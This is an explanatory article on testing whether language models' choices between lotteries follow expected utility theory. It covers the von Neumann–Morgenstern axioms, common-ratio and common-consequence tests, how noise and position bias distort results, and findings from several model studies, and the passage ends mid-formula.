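# Behavioral tests of whether language model choices follow expected utility over stated outcome probabilities

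## Lotteries, expected utility and the question the tests ask

Expected utility theory is the prevailing account of rational choice under uncertainty. An agent that follows it assigns a value to each possible result of an option, multiplies each value by the result's probability, and adds the products to get the option's expected utility. It then takes the option with the highest expected utility. Economists and psychologists have compared people with this standard for decades, often by offering them gambles. Researchers now put similar choices to large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A typical prompt asks the model to choose between a certain outcome and a percentage chance of a better one. The researchers then change the percentage and check whether the answers change as the theory requires. They want to learn whether information about probabilities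 affects a model's choices only by changing each option's expected utility.

### Lotteries and utilities

An outcome is anything the agent might end up with, such as a sum of money, a holiday or a change in the law. A lottery is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a given probability. In *From Axioms to Algorithms*, a computer-checked proof of the theorem described below, Li (2025) defines a lottery as a function p that gives each outcome o a probability p(o) of zero or more, with the probabilities adding up to one. A sure outcome is also a lottery, one that gives that outcome probability 1.

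The prizes of a lottery can themselves be lotteries. Suppose one lottery gives a car with probability 0.7 and cash with probability 0.3, while another gives the car with probability 0.2, cash with 0.3 and a vacation with 0.5. An agent plays the first lottery with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. The resulting lottery, which decision theorists call a mixture, gives the car with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5 and, by the same calculation, cash with probability 0.3 and the vacation with 0.2.

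A utility function u assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of a lottery L is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(L) = Σ p(o)u(o)

The order of utilities is enough to choose between sure outcomes but not between lotteries, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* shows with a small calculation. One lottery gives an even chance of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. Their expected utilities are 3 and 2.5, so the first looks better. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second lottery's expected utility to 5, so the second now looks better.

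*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to pairwise choices between outcomes by seven models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.4-mini, GLM-5.1, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-Plus). The utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average, which is good evidence of a stable ranking but no evidence about how these models combine values with probabilities.

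### The four axioms and the theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in 1944 which patterns of preference amount to maximizing expected utility. Write A ≽ B when the agent likes lottery A at least as much as lottery B, A ≻ B when it likes A strictly more, and A ~ B when it is indifferent. Write pA + (1 − p)C for the mixture that leads to A with probability p and otherwise to C. The axioms, in the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives, are these:

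- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries. For all A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- Transitivity: its preferences do not run in circles. If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle. If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, there is a probability p such that B ~ pA + (1 − p)C.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which one the agent prefers. For every p above 0 and up to 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C.

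The usual defense of transitivity is that an agent with circular preferences would pay a little for each trade around the circle and end up with what it had at the start, minus the money. Continuity implies that people who prefer $10 to nothing, and nothing to death, would accept some small enough risk of death for $10. Few people would say they accept any such risk, but the same people cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of being killed.

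Independence has caused the most trouble. In one example, a ticket is drawn from 100 numbered tickets. The first option pays $2,400 whatever the ticket. The second pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the sure $2,400, but then prefer the second option when tickets 35 to 100 are changed to pay nothing under both options. No utility function fits both choices, even though the change was the same for each option. This is the Allais paradox, named after the economist Maurice Allais. Which axiom is at fault is open to dispute. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, notes that the philosopher Isaac Levi accounted for the same choices by keeping independence and dropping the assumption that any two options are comparable.

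Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that A ≽ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B). The function is unique except for its scale and zero point. If u fits the preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. An outcome's position between two others is therefore meaningful, but a utility of 60 means nothing by itself and cannot be compared with another model's 60.

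The theorem concerns only consistency. As *Revealed Rationality* (2026) puts it, an agent that satisfies the axioms acts on some set of beliefs and some utility function, "but both could be terrible". The proof also doesn't involve anything that happens inside the agent. Philosophers disagree about whether utility is a real quantity, such as strength of desire, or just a convenient way to write down preferences. Helzner is similarly cautious about testing. He checks whether an agent's choices are consistent with one another, without using an answer key or attributing any particular internal computation to the agent.

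### One choice to measure, another to test

A worked example shows how this becomes an experiment. Let the outcomes be nothing, a small prize and a large prize. Since the scale is free, set u(nothing) = 0 and u(large prize) = 100. Offer the agent a choice between the small prize for sure and a chance p of the large one (otherwise nothing), and raise p step by step. Suppose the agent takes the small prize as long as p is below 0.6 and switches to the lottery above that. At 0.6 it is indifferent, so the two options must have the same expected utility:

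u(small prize) = 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60

The method goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926. So far it has measured the utility of the small prize but barely tested expected utility theory. If the agent had switched at 0.3 or 0.9, we would have assigned the small prize a utility of 30 or 90, and the theory would have fitted just as well.

The test then offers the agent another choice, whose answer follows from the utilities already measured. The agent chooses between a 20% chance of the large prize and a 30% chance of the small one. The expected utilities are 0.2 × 100 = 20 and 0.3 × 60 = 18, so an agent that maximizes expected utility must take the 20% chance. Strictly preferring the 30% chance would require a utility above 66.7 for the small prize, which the first choice ruled out. Rescaling the utilities doesn't change the order of the lotteries. With u(nothing) = 10 and u(large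 prize) = 210, the small prize has a utility of 130 and the two lotteries have expected utilities of 50 and 46.

One can reach the same verdict without any utilities. The agent finds the small prize exactly as good as a 60% chance of the large one. Independence then allows the swap of one for the other inside a lottery. A 30% chance of the small prize is therefore as good as a 30% chance of a 60% chance of the large prize, which is an 18% chance of it. And 20% beats 18%. (The gap is narrow, and an agent whose answers vary from one query to the next would need many repetitions to show it.)

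### From belief to action

The prediction of 20 against 18 depends on odds affecting the agent's choice in only one way. Outcome mediation is the hypothesis that a belief changes a choice only by changing the expected evaluation of the options' outcomes. The chain runs from a belief about what will happen, to an evaluation of each option by its expected outcomes, to an action. In the example, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 raises the evaluation of the lottery from 50 to 70, above the 60 of the small prize, and the choice changes only for that reason. "Belief" and "evaluation" are names for positions in this chain, and whether a language model has beliefs in any richer sense is a separate question.

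An agent might instead refuse anything called "a gamble", whatever the odds, and take the small prize whether p is 0.5, 0.7 or 0.99. Its belief that the option is a gamble affects its choice, but not through how good the outcomes are. If the agent prefers the large prize for certain to the small one but refuses every chance of it short of certainty, it violates continuity, because no value of p makes it indifferent.

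An experiment can only test a limited number of odds, though. If the large prize is worth 100, an agent that refuses a 99% chance of it in favor of a certain small prize might be following a rule against gambles, or it might value the small prize at more than 99. Distinguishing these explanations requires another choice. An agent that values the small prize that highly must prefer a 30% chance of it (worth about 29.7) to a 20% chance of the large prize (worth 20), whereas a rule against gambles gives no guidance when both options are gambles.

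*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) reports behavior close to that of the refusing agent. The experiment offered Qwen-3-4B, a small model that can write out its reasoning before answering, a choice between a guaranteed sum S and a chance p of a larger gain G. With a neutral prompt and reasoning turned on, the model switched sharply from the sure sum to the gamble once pG exceeded S. When the prompt told it to act out fear, it almost never gambled anywhere in the tested range. In the paper's illustration of this reasoning, the model calculates that the gamble has the higher expected value but declines it because the user asked for fear, so the odds don't affect its choice.

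A defender of expected utility can reply that the gambling itself is part of the outcome. If having gambled lowers utility by 40 units, a 99% chance of the large prize is worth 99 − 40 = 59, just under the 60 of the sure small prize, so refusing the gamble is consistent with the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that the character of an act may feature in all of its outcomes, but also records the worry that with enough of this freedom the theory excludes nothing. Experimenters therefore have to restrict what utility may depend on before they look at the choices. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lets utility depend on the action and the true state of the world, but not on the text that the model reads. The paper points out that without this restriction, one could rationalize any behavior by giving the highest utility to whatever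 the model did.

Developers need to know where the chain goes wrong because different failures call for different remedies. Yamin and colleagues give the example of a medical agent that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. The agent may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may treat questions as a burden on the patient. The last link can also fail by itself. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) separately estimated beliefs about the state of the world and the values of actions for models that moved through grid worlds described in text. The models often represented the relevant information more reliably than they acted on it.

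### Where the probabilities come from

A stated probability is one that the experimenter writes into the prompt, as in "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0", an example from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). That paper also uses implicit lotteries, which are uncertain prospects described without numbers, such as a Democrat winning the U.S. presidency in 2028. To evaluate that prospect, the model must itself supply the chances of the various candidates. An elicited probability is one that the model reports when asked. Yamin and colleagues, for instance, ask for the probability that a patient has a certain condition and then compare the answer with the model's decisions about such patients.

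Stated odds give the experimenter the most control. Suppose an agent is indifferent between the small prize for sure and the large prize if it rains tomorrow. The small prize might be worth 60 to an agent who puts the probability of rain at 0.6, or 40 to one who puts it at 0.4. The choice alone isn't enough to tell which is true. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that a sufficiently rich and consistent set of preferences determines a unique probability function and a utility function (again up to scale and zero point), but his proof needs preferences over a vast range of artificial options. With realistic amounts of simulated data, Helzner found that changes in the estimated beliefs could be offset by changes in the estimated utilities, and that the choices barely constrained either.

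Choices with known odds solve this in principle, because they make the utilities identifiable. In Helzner's design, however, replacing other choices with these while keeping the total number fixed narrowed the uncertainty about the utilities by less than 1%. A test therefore needs lotteries in which a change in utility would change the choice, as well as odds stated in the prompt.

Tests that use stated odds also assume that the model takes the number at face value. It might instead respond to "90%" in a prompt as it would to a vague "probably". Tests that elicit probabilities from the model avoid this assumption, but they assume that the number the model reports is connected to its choices, and it may not be.

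### How to put a choice to a model

Most experiments use forced choice. Mazeika and colleagues describe two states of the world as options A and B, ask the model which it would prefer, and instruct it to respond with only the letter. Usually nothing is at stake, since the model receives no prize. Yamin and colleagues assume nothing about the model's utility function, partly because they consider it difficult to give a model credible incentives in a simulation. Forced choice also makes completeness nearly trivial, because a model that must answer always picks something. Mazeika and colleagues therefore look at how decisive and consistent the picks are when the wording of the comparison changes.

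Each query normally goes into a fresh context that contains no text from earlier questions. This separation is hard to arrange with people, and asking them for their beliefs can change what they do next. Yamin and colleagues avoid this problem by asking a model for its probability in one context and its decision in another.

The same prompt can produce different answers, so researchers repeat it and record the choice share, the fraction of independent queries in which the model picks a given option. The switching point in the worked example then becomes the probability at which the lottery's choice share passes one half. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) instead uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible next words. With either method, the order of the options can affect the result. Mazeika and colleagues present every pair in both orders and pool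 the answers, so that a habit of answering "A" isn't mistaken for a preference. But a model that always answers "A" then has a pooled share of exactly one half, as does an indifferent model, so the pooled share is best read alongside the share for each order.

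## How changes in the stated odds become a test

An experimenter might offer a model a choice between a sure $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000, with a 20% chance of nothing. The table lists five changes an experimenter can make to such a pair and how each affects the gap, which is the expected utility of the safer option minus that of the riskier one.

| Change | Example | Effect on the gap | What expected utility requires |
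|---|---|---|---|
| Raise one option's chance of the better outcome | The 80% chance of $4,000 becomes 90% | Moves toward the risky option | An agent that preferred the risky option still does; one that preferred the sure $3,000 may switch |
| Scale all winning chances by a common factor (common ratio) | 100% and 80% become 25% and 20% | Shrinks to a quarter, same sign | Same preference |
| Mix in a shared lottery, then swap it for another (common consequence) | A sure 17 francs against a 15% chance of 23 and an 80% chance of 17 becomes a 20% chance of 17 against a 15% chance of 23 | None | Same preference |
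| Split a lottery into two stages | A 25% chance of reaching a round that pays either $3,000 for sure or $4,000 with 80% probability; the agent chooses beforehand | None, compared with 25% against 20% in one stage | Same preference as in one stage |
| Keep the odds and change only the wording | "80% chance of $4,000" becomes "20% chance of nothing, otherwise $4,000" | None | Same preference |

The easiest test to pass is one that raises the chance of a good outcome. An agent that underrates every probability still prefers a 90% chance of a prize to an 80% chance of the same prize. Passing therefore shows that the stated odds affect the choice, but not that they affect it in the way expected utility requires.

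The common-ratio and common-consequence changes are stricter tests because their predictions come from the independence axiom. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, $3,000 a utility of 3.6 and $4,000 a utility of 4, the gap in the original pair is 3.6 − 0.8 × 4 = 0.4. After scaling, it is 0.25 × 3.6 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.1, smaller but still positive. The example in francs comes from *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, an experiment by Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues with students in Zurich. As in the Allais paradox, the change removes the same part of both options, here an 80% chance of 17 francs, and leaves the gap unchanged at 0.2u(17) − 0.15u(23).

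The two-stage version tests whether an agent's choices depend only on the final probability of each outcome. A language model may also fail it by multiplying 0.25 by 0.8 incorrectly, so it helps to ask for the product in a separate query.

### How noise imitates a violation

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported a common-ratio experiment in which 80% of people chose the safe option in the original pair and 65% chose the risky option in the scaled pair. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) discuss what such results can prove when choices are noisy in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*. Putting both choices to a language model many times and counting the contradictions is misleading if the model's answers vary.

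A random utility model describes this kind of variation. The agent adds a random term to each option's utility and picks the option with the higher total. If the random terms are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the result is the logit formula:

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λd))

Here d is the gap and λ is the precision, which is high when there is little noise. If λ is 5, then λd in the original pair is 5 × 0.4 = 2, and the agent picks the $3,000 option 88% of the time. In the scaled pair, λd is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the share falls to 62%.

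If we match one answer from the original pair with one from the scaled pair, the classic reversal (safe in the original, risky in the scaled) appears in 0.88 × 0.38, or about 33.4%, of the matches. The opposite reversal appears in 0.12 × 0.62, or about 7.4%. A pass/fail count would give this agent a failure rate of about 41%, although it satisfies expected utility apart from noise.

Comparing the two kinds of reversal corrects for noise only if random slips go both ways equally often. Here the classic reversal is more than four times as common, because scaling the odds shrinks the gap between the options but not the noise, so most of the slips happen in the scaled pair. The common-consequence change doesn't change the gap, so the same agent would pick the safe option equally often before and after it, provided that a lottery with three outcomes is no noisier to evaluate than one with two.

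A language model scores every possible next token (a word or word piece) and picks one at random, with a setting called temperature controlling how strongly the pick favors the highest score. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* proves that this procedure is exactly a random utility model, with the scores as utilities and temperature as the scale of the noise. If the scores are proportional to expected utilities, halving the temperature doubles λ. In the example, the shares become 98% and 73%, and the rates of the two reversals become 26% and 1%. The proof applies to any scores, so the test must still determine whether they follow expected utility.

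Noise can also enter before the agent combines utilities with probabilities. In the random expected utility model, which the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer axiomatized in 2006, the agent draws fresh utilities for the prizes on each occasion and then maximizes expected utility exactly. Multiplying both winning chances by one quarter can't change which option has the higher expected utility on a given draw, so an agent that takes the safe option 88% of the time in the original pair does the same in the scaled pair. If the draws are independent, each kind of reversal, from safe to risky or from risky to safe, makes up about 10% of the paired answers.

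### Paired choices and paired valuations

Echenique and Tserenjigmid distinguish two tests of paired choices. Their weak test requires the safe option to be chosen equally often in both pairs, while their strong test requires only that the majority preference stay the same. The logit agent chooses the safe option 88% of the time in the first pair and 62% in the second, so it fails the weak test and passes the strong one. Among Kahneman and Tversky's participants, the shares were 80% and 35%, which fail both tests.

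Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that the weak test is unbiased under random expected utility, whatever the distribution of the utility shocks. It is biased when independent noise of constant size is added to expected utility, as in the logit example. The strong test is unbiased in both cases. If the noise is symmetric around zero, the agent chooses the safe option at least half the time exactly when the gap is zero or more, and multiplying the gap by a positive number doesn't change its sign. The result holds even if one pair is noisier than the other. It also holds for agents that misread the probabilities, as long as their errors are symmetric around zero and meet some conditions on how they depend on one another. It doesn't cover an agent that regularly reads 20% as 30%, but that agent departs from expected utility over the stated odds anyway.

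*Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) proposed a different remedy, which was to ask participants for valuations. For the original pair, the experimenter asks what sure amount is as good as an 80% chance of $4,000. For the scaled pair, the experimenter asks what amount, at a 25% chance, is as good as a 20% chance of $4,000. Expected utility requires the same answer m to both questions, since u(m) = 0.8 × u($4,000) in each case. When answers are noisy, the experimenter can compare the two averages (the mean test) or check whether each answer is the larger one half the time (the sign test).

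The mean test gives wrong results when utility isn't proportional to money. Suppose utility is the square root of money. Without noise, both valuations are (0.8 × √4000)² = $2,560. If each comparison has noise with a standard deviation of 5 utility units, the average valuation in the original pair becomes 2,560 + 5² = $2,585. In the scaled pair, the utility of the stated amount has only a quarter of the weight, so it must change four times as much to offset the same noise, and the average becomes 2,560 + 20² = $2,960. An experimenter would see a common ratio effect of $375 that comes entirely from noise.

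Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove a more general result for agents whose utility is money raised to a power between 0 and 1. If the original risky option wins more than half the time, any two positive average valuations are compatible with expected utility for some power and some symmetric noise. The sign test is more reliable, since McGranaghan and colleagues show that it is unbiased when the errors in the two valuations are jointly symmetric around a common median. But Echenique and Tserenjigmid show that it can give any result if the errors are correlated in ways that break this symmetry, and that even independent errors in perceived odds can bias it.

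The objection about correlation is weaker for language models, because answers sampled independently in separate contexts have independent errors. The objection about misperceived odds still applies. A model asked for a valuation may also report a number unconnected to its choices, so majority choices from repeated queries are safer evidence than stated valuations.

In human data, the results depend on the test used. McGranaghan and colleagues found no systematic common ratio preference in the valuations of 900 participants. Across 143 earlier experimental designs, Echenique and Tserenjigmid found a common ratio effect in 79% under the weak test and 41% under the strong test, with the reverse effect in 7%. In the paired choices from McGranaghan and colleagues' 2024 study, the common ratio effect and its reverse each appear in 10% of designs under the strong test. Noise may therefore account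 for much of the classic finding, but probably not all of it.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They had 115 students choose between lotteries in 18 pairs, showed each pair 11 times, and recorded response times. People tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better, so a test that combines how often they choose each option with how quickly they choose it can establish a preference without assuming a particular shape for the noise. The test established a preference in almost 90% of cases, and both common ratio and common consequence reversals remained. The method doesn't carry over directly to a language model that answers with a single token, because the model does roughly the same amount of computation whether the choice is easy or hard.

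### Pairs that are hard enough to fail

A model can also pass because all the choices were easy. Almost any agent prefers a sure $3,000 to a 10% chance of $4,000, and still prefers the safer option after the odds are scaled. Echenique and Tserenjigmid tested 3,645 combinations of prizes and odds on an agent that follows prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities before using them. Only 383 combinations (10.5%) made the agent reverse its preference in the classic direction, and in all of them the sure amount was within 20% of the lottery's expected value. On arbitrary pairs, the agent would therefore mostly appear to follow expected utility, even though it was built to violate it.

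The rule for deciding whether choices fit expected utility also affects power. One lenient rule accepts expected utility whenever the choice shares could have come from a mixture of agents that each have consistent preferences and pick their preferred option at least half the time. In 10,000 simulated experiments with a prospect theory agent and 100 choices per pair, this rule rejected expected utility 3 times, while the strong test rejected it 9,727 times.

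The lenient rule guards against a problem with pooled data. Suppose two of every three agents prefer the safe option, picking it every time in the original pair and 51% of the time in the scaled pair, while the rest always pick the risky option. The pooled shares for the safe option are then 67% and 34%, which fail the strong test even though no agent has changed its preference. With language models, researchers can easily avoid this problem by querying each model repeatedly and judging it by its own shares.

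The pairs should also be tailored to each model. The experimenter can raise the risky option's odds until the model is close to indifferent, then build scaled pairs from choices just on the safe side of that point. The classic reversal, from the safe option to the risky one, cannot appear if the model already prefers the risky option in the original pair. The pairs should also cover more than one region of prizes and odds. *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) maps both kinds of preference across many combinations and reports regularities that contradict the leading alternatives to expected utility. Pairs chosen to detect the violations that one of those alternatives predicts may miss violations of another kind.

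Close choices require many queries. With 40 queries and a true share of one half, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way, so an observed share of 62% can't be distinguished from indifference. If the true share is 62%, it takes about 130 queries, by the usual approximation, to have an 80% chance of showing that it is more than half. An exactly indifferent agent's two estimated shares will also fall on opposite sides of one half about half the time, so the experimenter should record a violation only when one share is clearly above one half and the other clearly below.

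### Controls for a language model

Showing each pair in both orders removes the average effect of position, but the test can become less sensitive. Suppose the logit agent also tends to answer "A", which adds 2 to the exponent λd when the safe option is labeled "A" and subtracts 2 when it isn't. In the scaled pair, the safe option's share is then 92% in one order and 18% in the other. The pooled share is 55% instead of 62%, still on the correct side of one half, but the experimenter needs more than twice as many queries to establish which side it is on.

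Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, report that Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" to one value dilemma in all 20 queries in each order of the options. The letter it chose most often was the same in both orders for 61% of 18 dilemmas through a subscription client, 39% through the developer interface and 22% with reasoning enabled. Mazeika and colleagues interpret such fixed answers as a way to express indifference when the prompt doesn't allow it. Their example is GPT-4o, which always picked "A" in one comparison with a sum of money but switched when the sum became much larger or smaller. A large change in the stated odds could therefore serve as a similar test. If the letter still stays fixed, indifference is a poor explanation.

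Position and label influence choices separately, so a full design also swaps the letters while keeping the options in the same order. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites evidence that the label token often matters more than the position, and concludes that permuting the options is the only workable remedy for hosted models that return only text. A fixed correction won't work because the position bias can change direction with the response format. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), GPT-5-mini leaned toward the first-listed option when it restated its answer openly and toward the last-listed one in forced choices.

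Studies should report temperature for similar reasons. At temperature 0, a model always takes the most likely token, so repeating the prompt gives no information about how close the choice was. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compared temperatures from 0 to 0.8 with 1.0 in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and found nearly identical rankings of countries. Temperature may therefore matter little for rankings, but common-ratio shares also depend on the size of the noise. When the answer is a single token, temperature can't change which of two options has the majority for a given order of the options. This doesn't hold for reasoning models. As *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) explains, they sample many tokens before answering, so temperature can also alter the considerations that lead to the choice.

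*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) shows why fresh contexts matter. With single trials, Kimi K2.5 took 94% of the gambles that had a higher expected value than the sure option and 10% of those with a lower one. In a condition with memory, the figures were 74% and 26%. GPT-5-nano's choices barely changed. Separate contexts also make the paired answers independent, so counting reversals adds no information beyond the two choice shares. To study carryover, an experimenter can leave the first answer in the conversation and run both question orders with both label mappings, as *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) does.

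Some pairs should have an answer that doesn't depend on the agent's attitude to risk. An 85% chance of $4,000 stochastically dominates an 80% chance of it, so anyone who prefers more money should take it. A higher expected value doesn't settle the choice in this way, because an agent that likes risk may reasonably take a gamble worth less on average than a sure sum. Some dominance checks should vary the prize and keep the odds equal, so that a model can't pass just by picking the larger percentage. These checks also help identify the kind of noise in a model's choices. The logit agent would take the dominated 80% chance 27% of the time, since the gap in expected utility is only 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, whereas an agent with random expected utility never would. Constant additive noise therefore poorly describes a model that always rejects dominated lotteries but varies on other close choices.

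Discarding refusals can decide a result. Suppose that in 100 queries a model picks the safe option 40 times, picks the risky one 30 times and refuses 30 times. The safe option has 57% of the answers, but its share could have been anywhere from 40% to 70% if the model had always chosen. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* measures the problem directly, as the total probability that a model gives to the permitted answers. Adding a "no preference" option isn't a complete solution. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), 7.8% of the items in a social-bias test switched between an answer and an abstention when only the positions of the options changed. Experimenters therefore have to rotate an abstention option through the positions like the others, and should report its share for each pair.

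## Direct tests of the axioms

An experimenter can test two of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, completeness and transitivity, without mentioning probabilities, for example by asking a model to compare a mug with a pen, a pen with a notebook, and a mug with a notebook. The other two, continuity and independence, concern probabilistic mixtures of outcomes, so testing them requires odds. A model could rank sure outcomes transitively and still ignore every percentage in its prompt. Using gambles as options helps only a little, because a model that always takes the gamble with the larger prize, whatever its odds, is also perfectly transitive.

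### Transitivity and other tests of consistent ranking

In an early test, *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-3.5 divide a budget between two goods at changing prices. Its choices scored above 0.997 on an index that equals 1 when some utility function fits them all. The index is the fraction to which the experimenter would have to shrink the budgets to remove any contradictions between choices. Suppose an agent has 100 points, good A costs 1 and good B costs 2, and the agent buys 10 A and 45 B. The prices then swap, and it buys 45 A and 10 B. Each time, it could have bought the other bundle for only 65 points, so the choices contradict each other and the index is 0.65.

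This agent had to spend most of its money on the more expensive good both times to score so low. An agent that always spends half its money on each good scores 1. Having only two goods also makes the test easier to pass, because any longer cycle of contradictory choices already contains two choices that contradict each other. An agent may also get a perfect score while ignoring the odds. Suppose the goods are assets and exactly one of them will pay out. If utility is the logarithm of money, expected utility requires spending 50% of the budget on an asset with a 50% chance of paying and 75% on one with a 75% chance. An agent that spends half on each asset regardless of the odds would still get a perfect score at either set of odds, provided the test changed only the prices.

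Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, used gambles designed to produce cycles. One set, from a 1969 experiment by Amos Tversky, runs from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00, and each step adds 1/24 to the chance and takes 25 cents off the prize. Some people choose the larger prize when they compare neighboring gambles, because the chances look so similar, but choose the better chance when they compare the two ends, so their preferences form a cycle.

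The experiment covered ten of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Half were base models, trained only to continue text, and half were chat or instruct models, trained further to answer users. Each model chose between the gambles in every pair within each of five sets of five, in both orders, in six formats and with ten random seeds, which makes 60,000 choices across the ten models. The models could answer with only a single token.

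Since the answers varied, Song and colleagues tested two probabilistic versions of transitivity. Write P(A,B) for the probability of choosing A over B.

- Weak stochastic transitivity concerns majorities. If P(A,B) and P(B,C) are both at least one half, P(A,C) must be too.
- The mixture model supposes that the agent draws a complete ranking at random for each choice and follows it. This requires P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) to be no more than 1.

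Neither transitive majorities nor the mixture model implies the other. If A is chosen over B with probability 0.9, B over C with probability 0.9, and A over C with probability 0.6, the majorities are transitive, but the mixture model fails. At least 80% of the rankings would have to put A above B and B above C, and therefore A above C. If the probabilities are instead 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, the mixture model holds, but the majorities form a cycle.

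Song and colleagues used Bayes factors, which measure how much better one model predicts the data than another, to compare each version of transitivity with a model that allows any choice probabilities. Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors gave substantial evidence against transitivity, ten against the mixture model and one against weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from chat or instruct models, including seven from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six occurred in the format that combined percentages with dollar signs, though the gambles were the same in every format.

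Song and colleagues found that the base models' choices consistently favored the mixture model, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because models that ignored the gambles would be expected to produce the same result. Always answering "Gamble 1" gives pooled shares of one half, which fit the mixture model comfortably. Because the mixture model allows only 5% of all possible combinations of choice probabilities, the Bayes factor in its favor could then be as high as 20. The chat and instruct models may have failed more often simply because their preferences were strong enough to contradict one another.

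Llama 2 dates from 2023 and Llama 3 from 2024, and neither reasons before answering. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tested twelve models in June 2026. Some were much newer, but they were also tested without reasoning. Each model chose between investment portfolios described by an expected return and a standard deviation, such as a 5% return with a 10% deviation or a 12% return with a 20% deviation. For seven models with public weights, the researchers read the probability of each answer from the model's scores for the next token. For the other five, they mostly estimated it from repeated queries.

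The study used six measures:

- Completeness is the probability that the model gives one of the permitted answers.
- Reflexivity is tested by offering the same portfolio as both A and B. The score is 1 if the model splits its probability evenly and 0 if it puts everything on one label.
- Monotonicity requires a preference for a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk.
- Transitivity is scored on triples in which the first two comparisons form a chain. The third must agree with the chain, which would happen half the time by chance.
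- Continuity requires a point of indifference somewhere on a path of portfolios that leads from one worse than a reference portfolio to one better.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the relative odds of choosing A or B to stay the same after the researchers add an option C that is worse than both. A score of 0.5 means that those odds tripled or fell to a third.

All twelve models scored 1.000 on monotonicity and continuity. Completeness was at least 0.9 for every model except Llama 3.1 70B, which gave about a quarter of its probability to tokens that weren't permitted answers.

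| Model | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Irrelevant alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
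| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 |

Cycles were therefore rare, with Claude 4.5 Haiku as the main exception. But the test was partly easy, because for the public-weight models, one portfolio was better on both counts in a third of the comparisons in the triples.

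The position bias behind the low reflexivity scores had little effect on those easy comparisons. When one portfolio was better on both return and risk, the seven public-weight models never chose by position. When a higher return came with a higher risk, they picked the same position in both orders 14% of the time, and this rose to 42% when the fitted utilities of the two portfolios were equal. The bias is therefore largest on close choices, which tests of expected utility depend on. Asking for an explanation before the answer increased the estimated position bias in all four models tested this way, and in Qwen 3 8B the bias also changed direction.

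Two of these measures have names similar to those of von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms but test different properties. Independence of irrelevant alternatives concerns adding a third option to the menu, while the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom concerns mixing a third lottery into both options. A model can satisfy either one and violate the other. The continuity measure varies returns and deviations rather than mixing a better portfolio and a worse one in stated proportions.

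The study also fitted each model's choices with the formula

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

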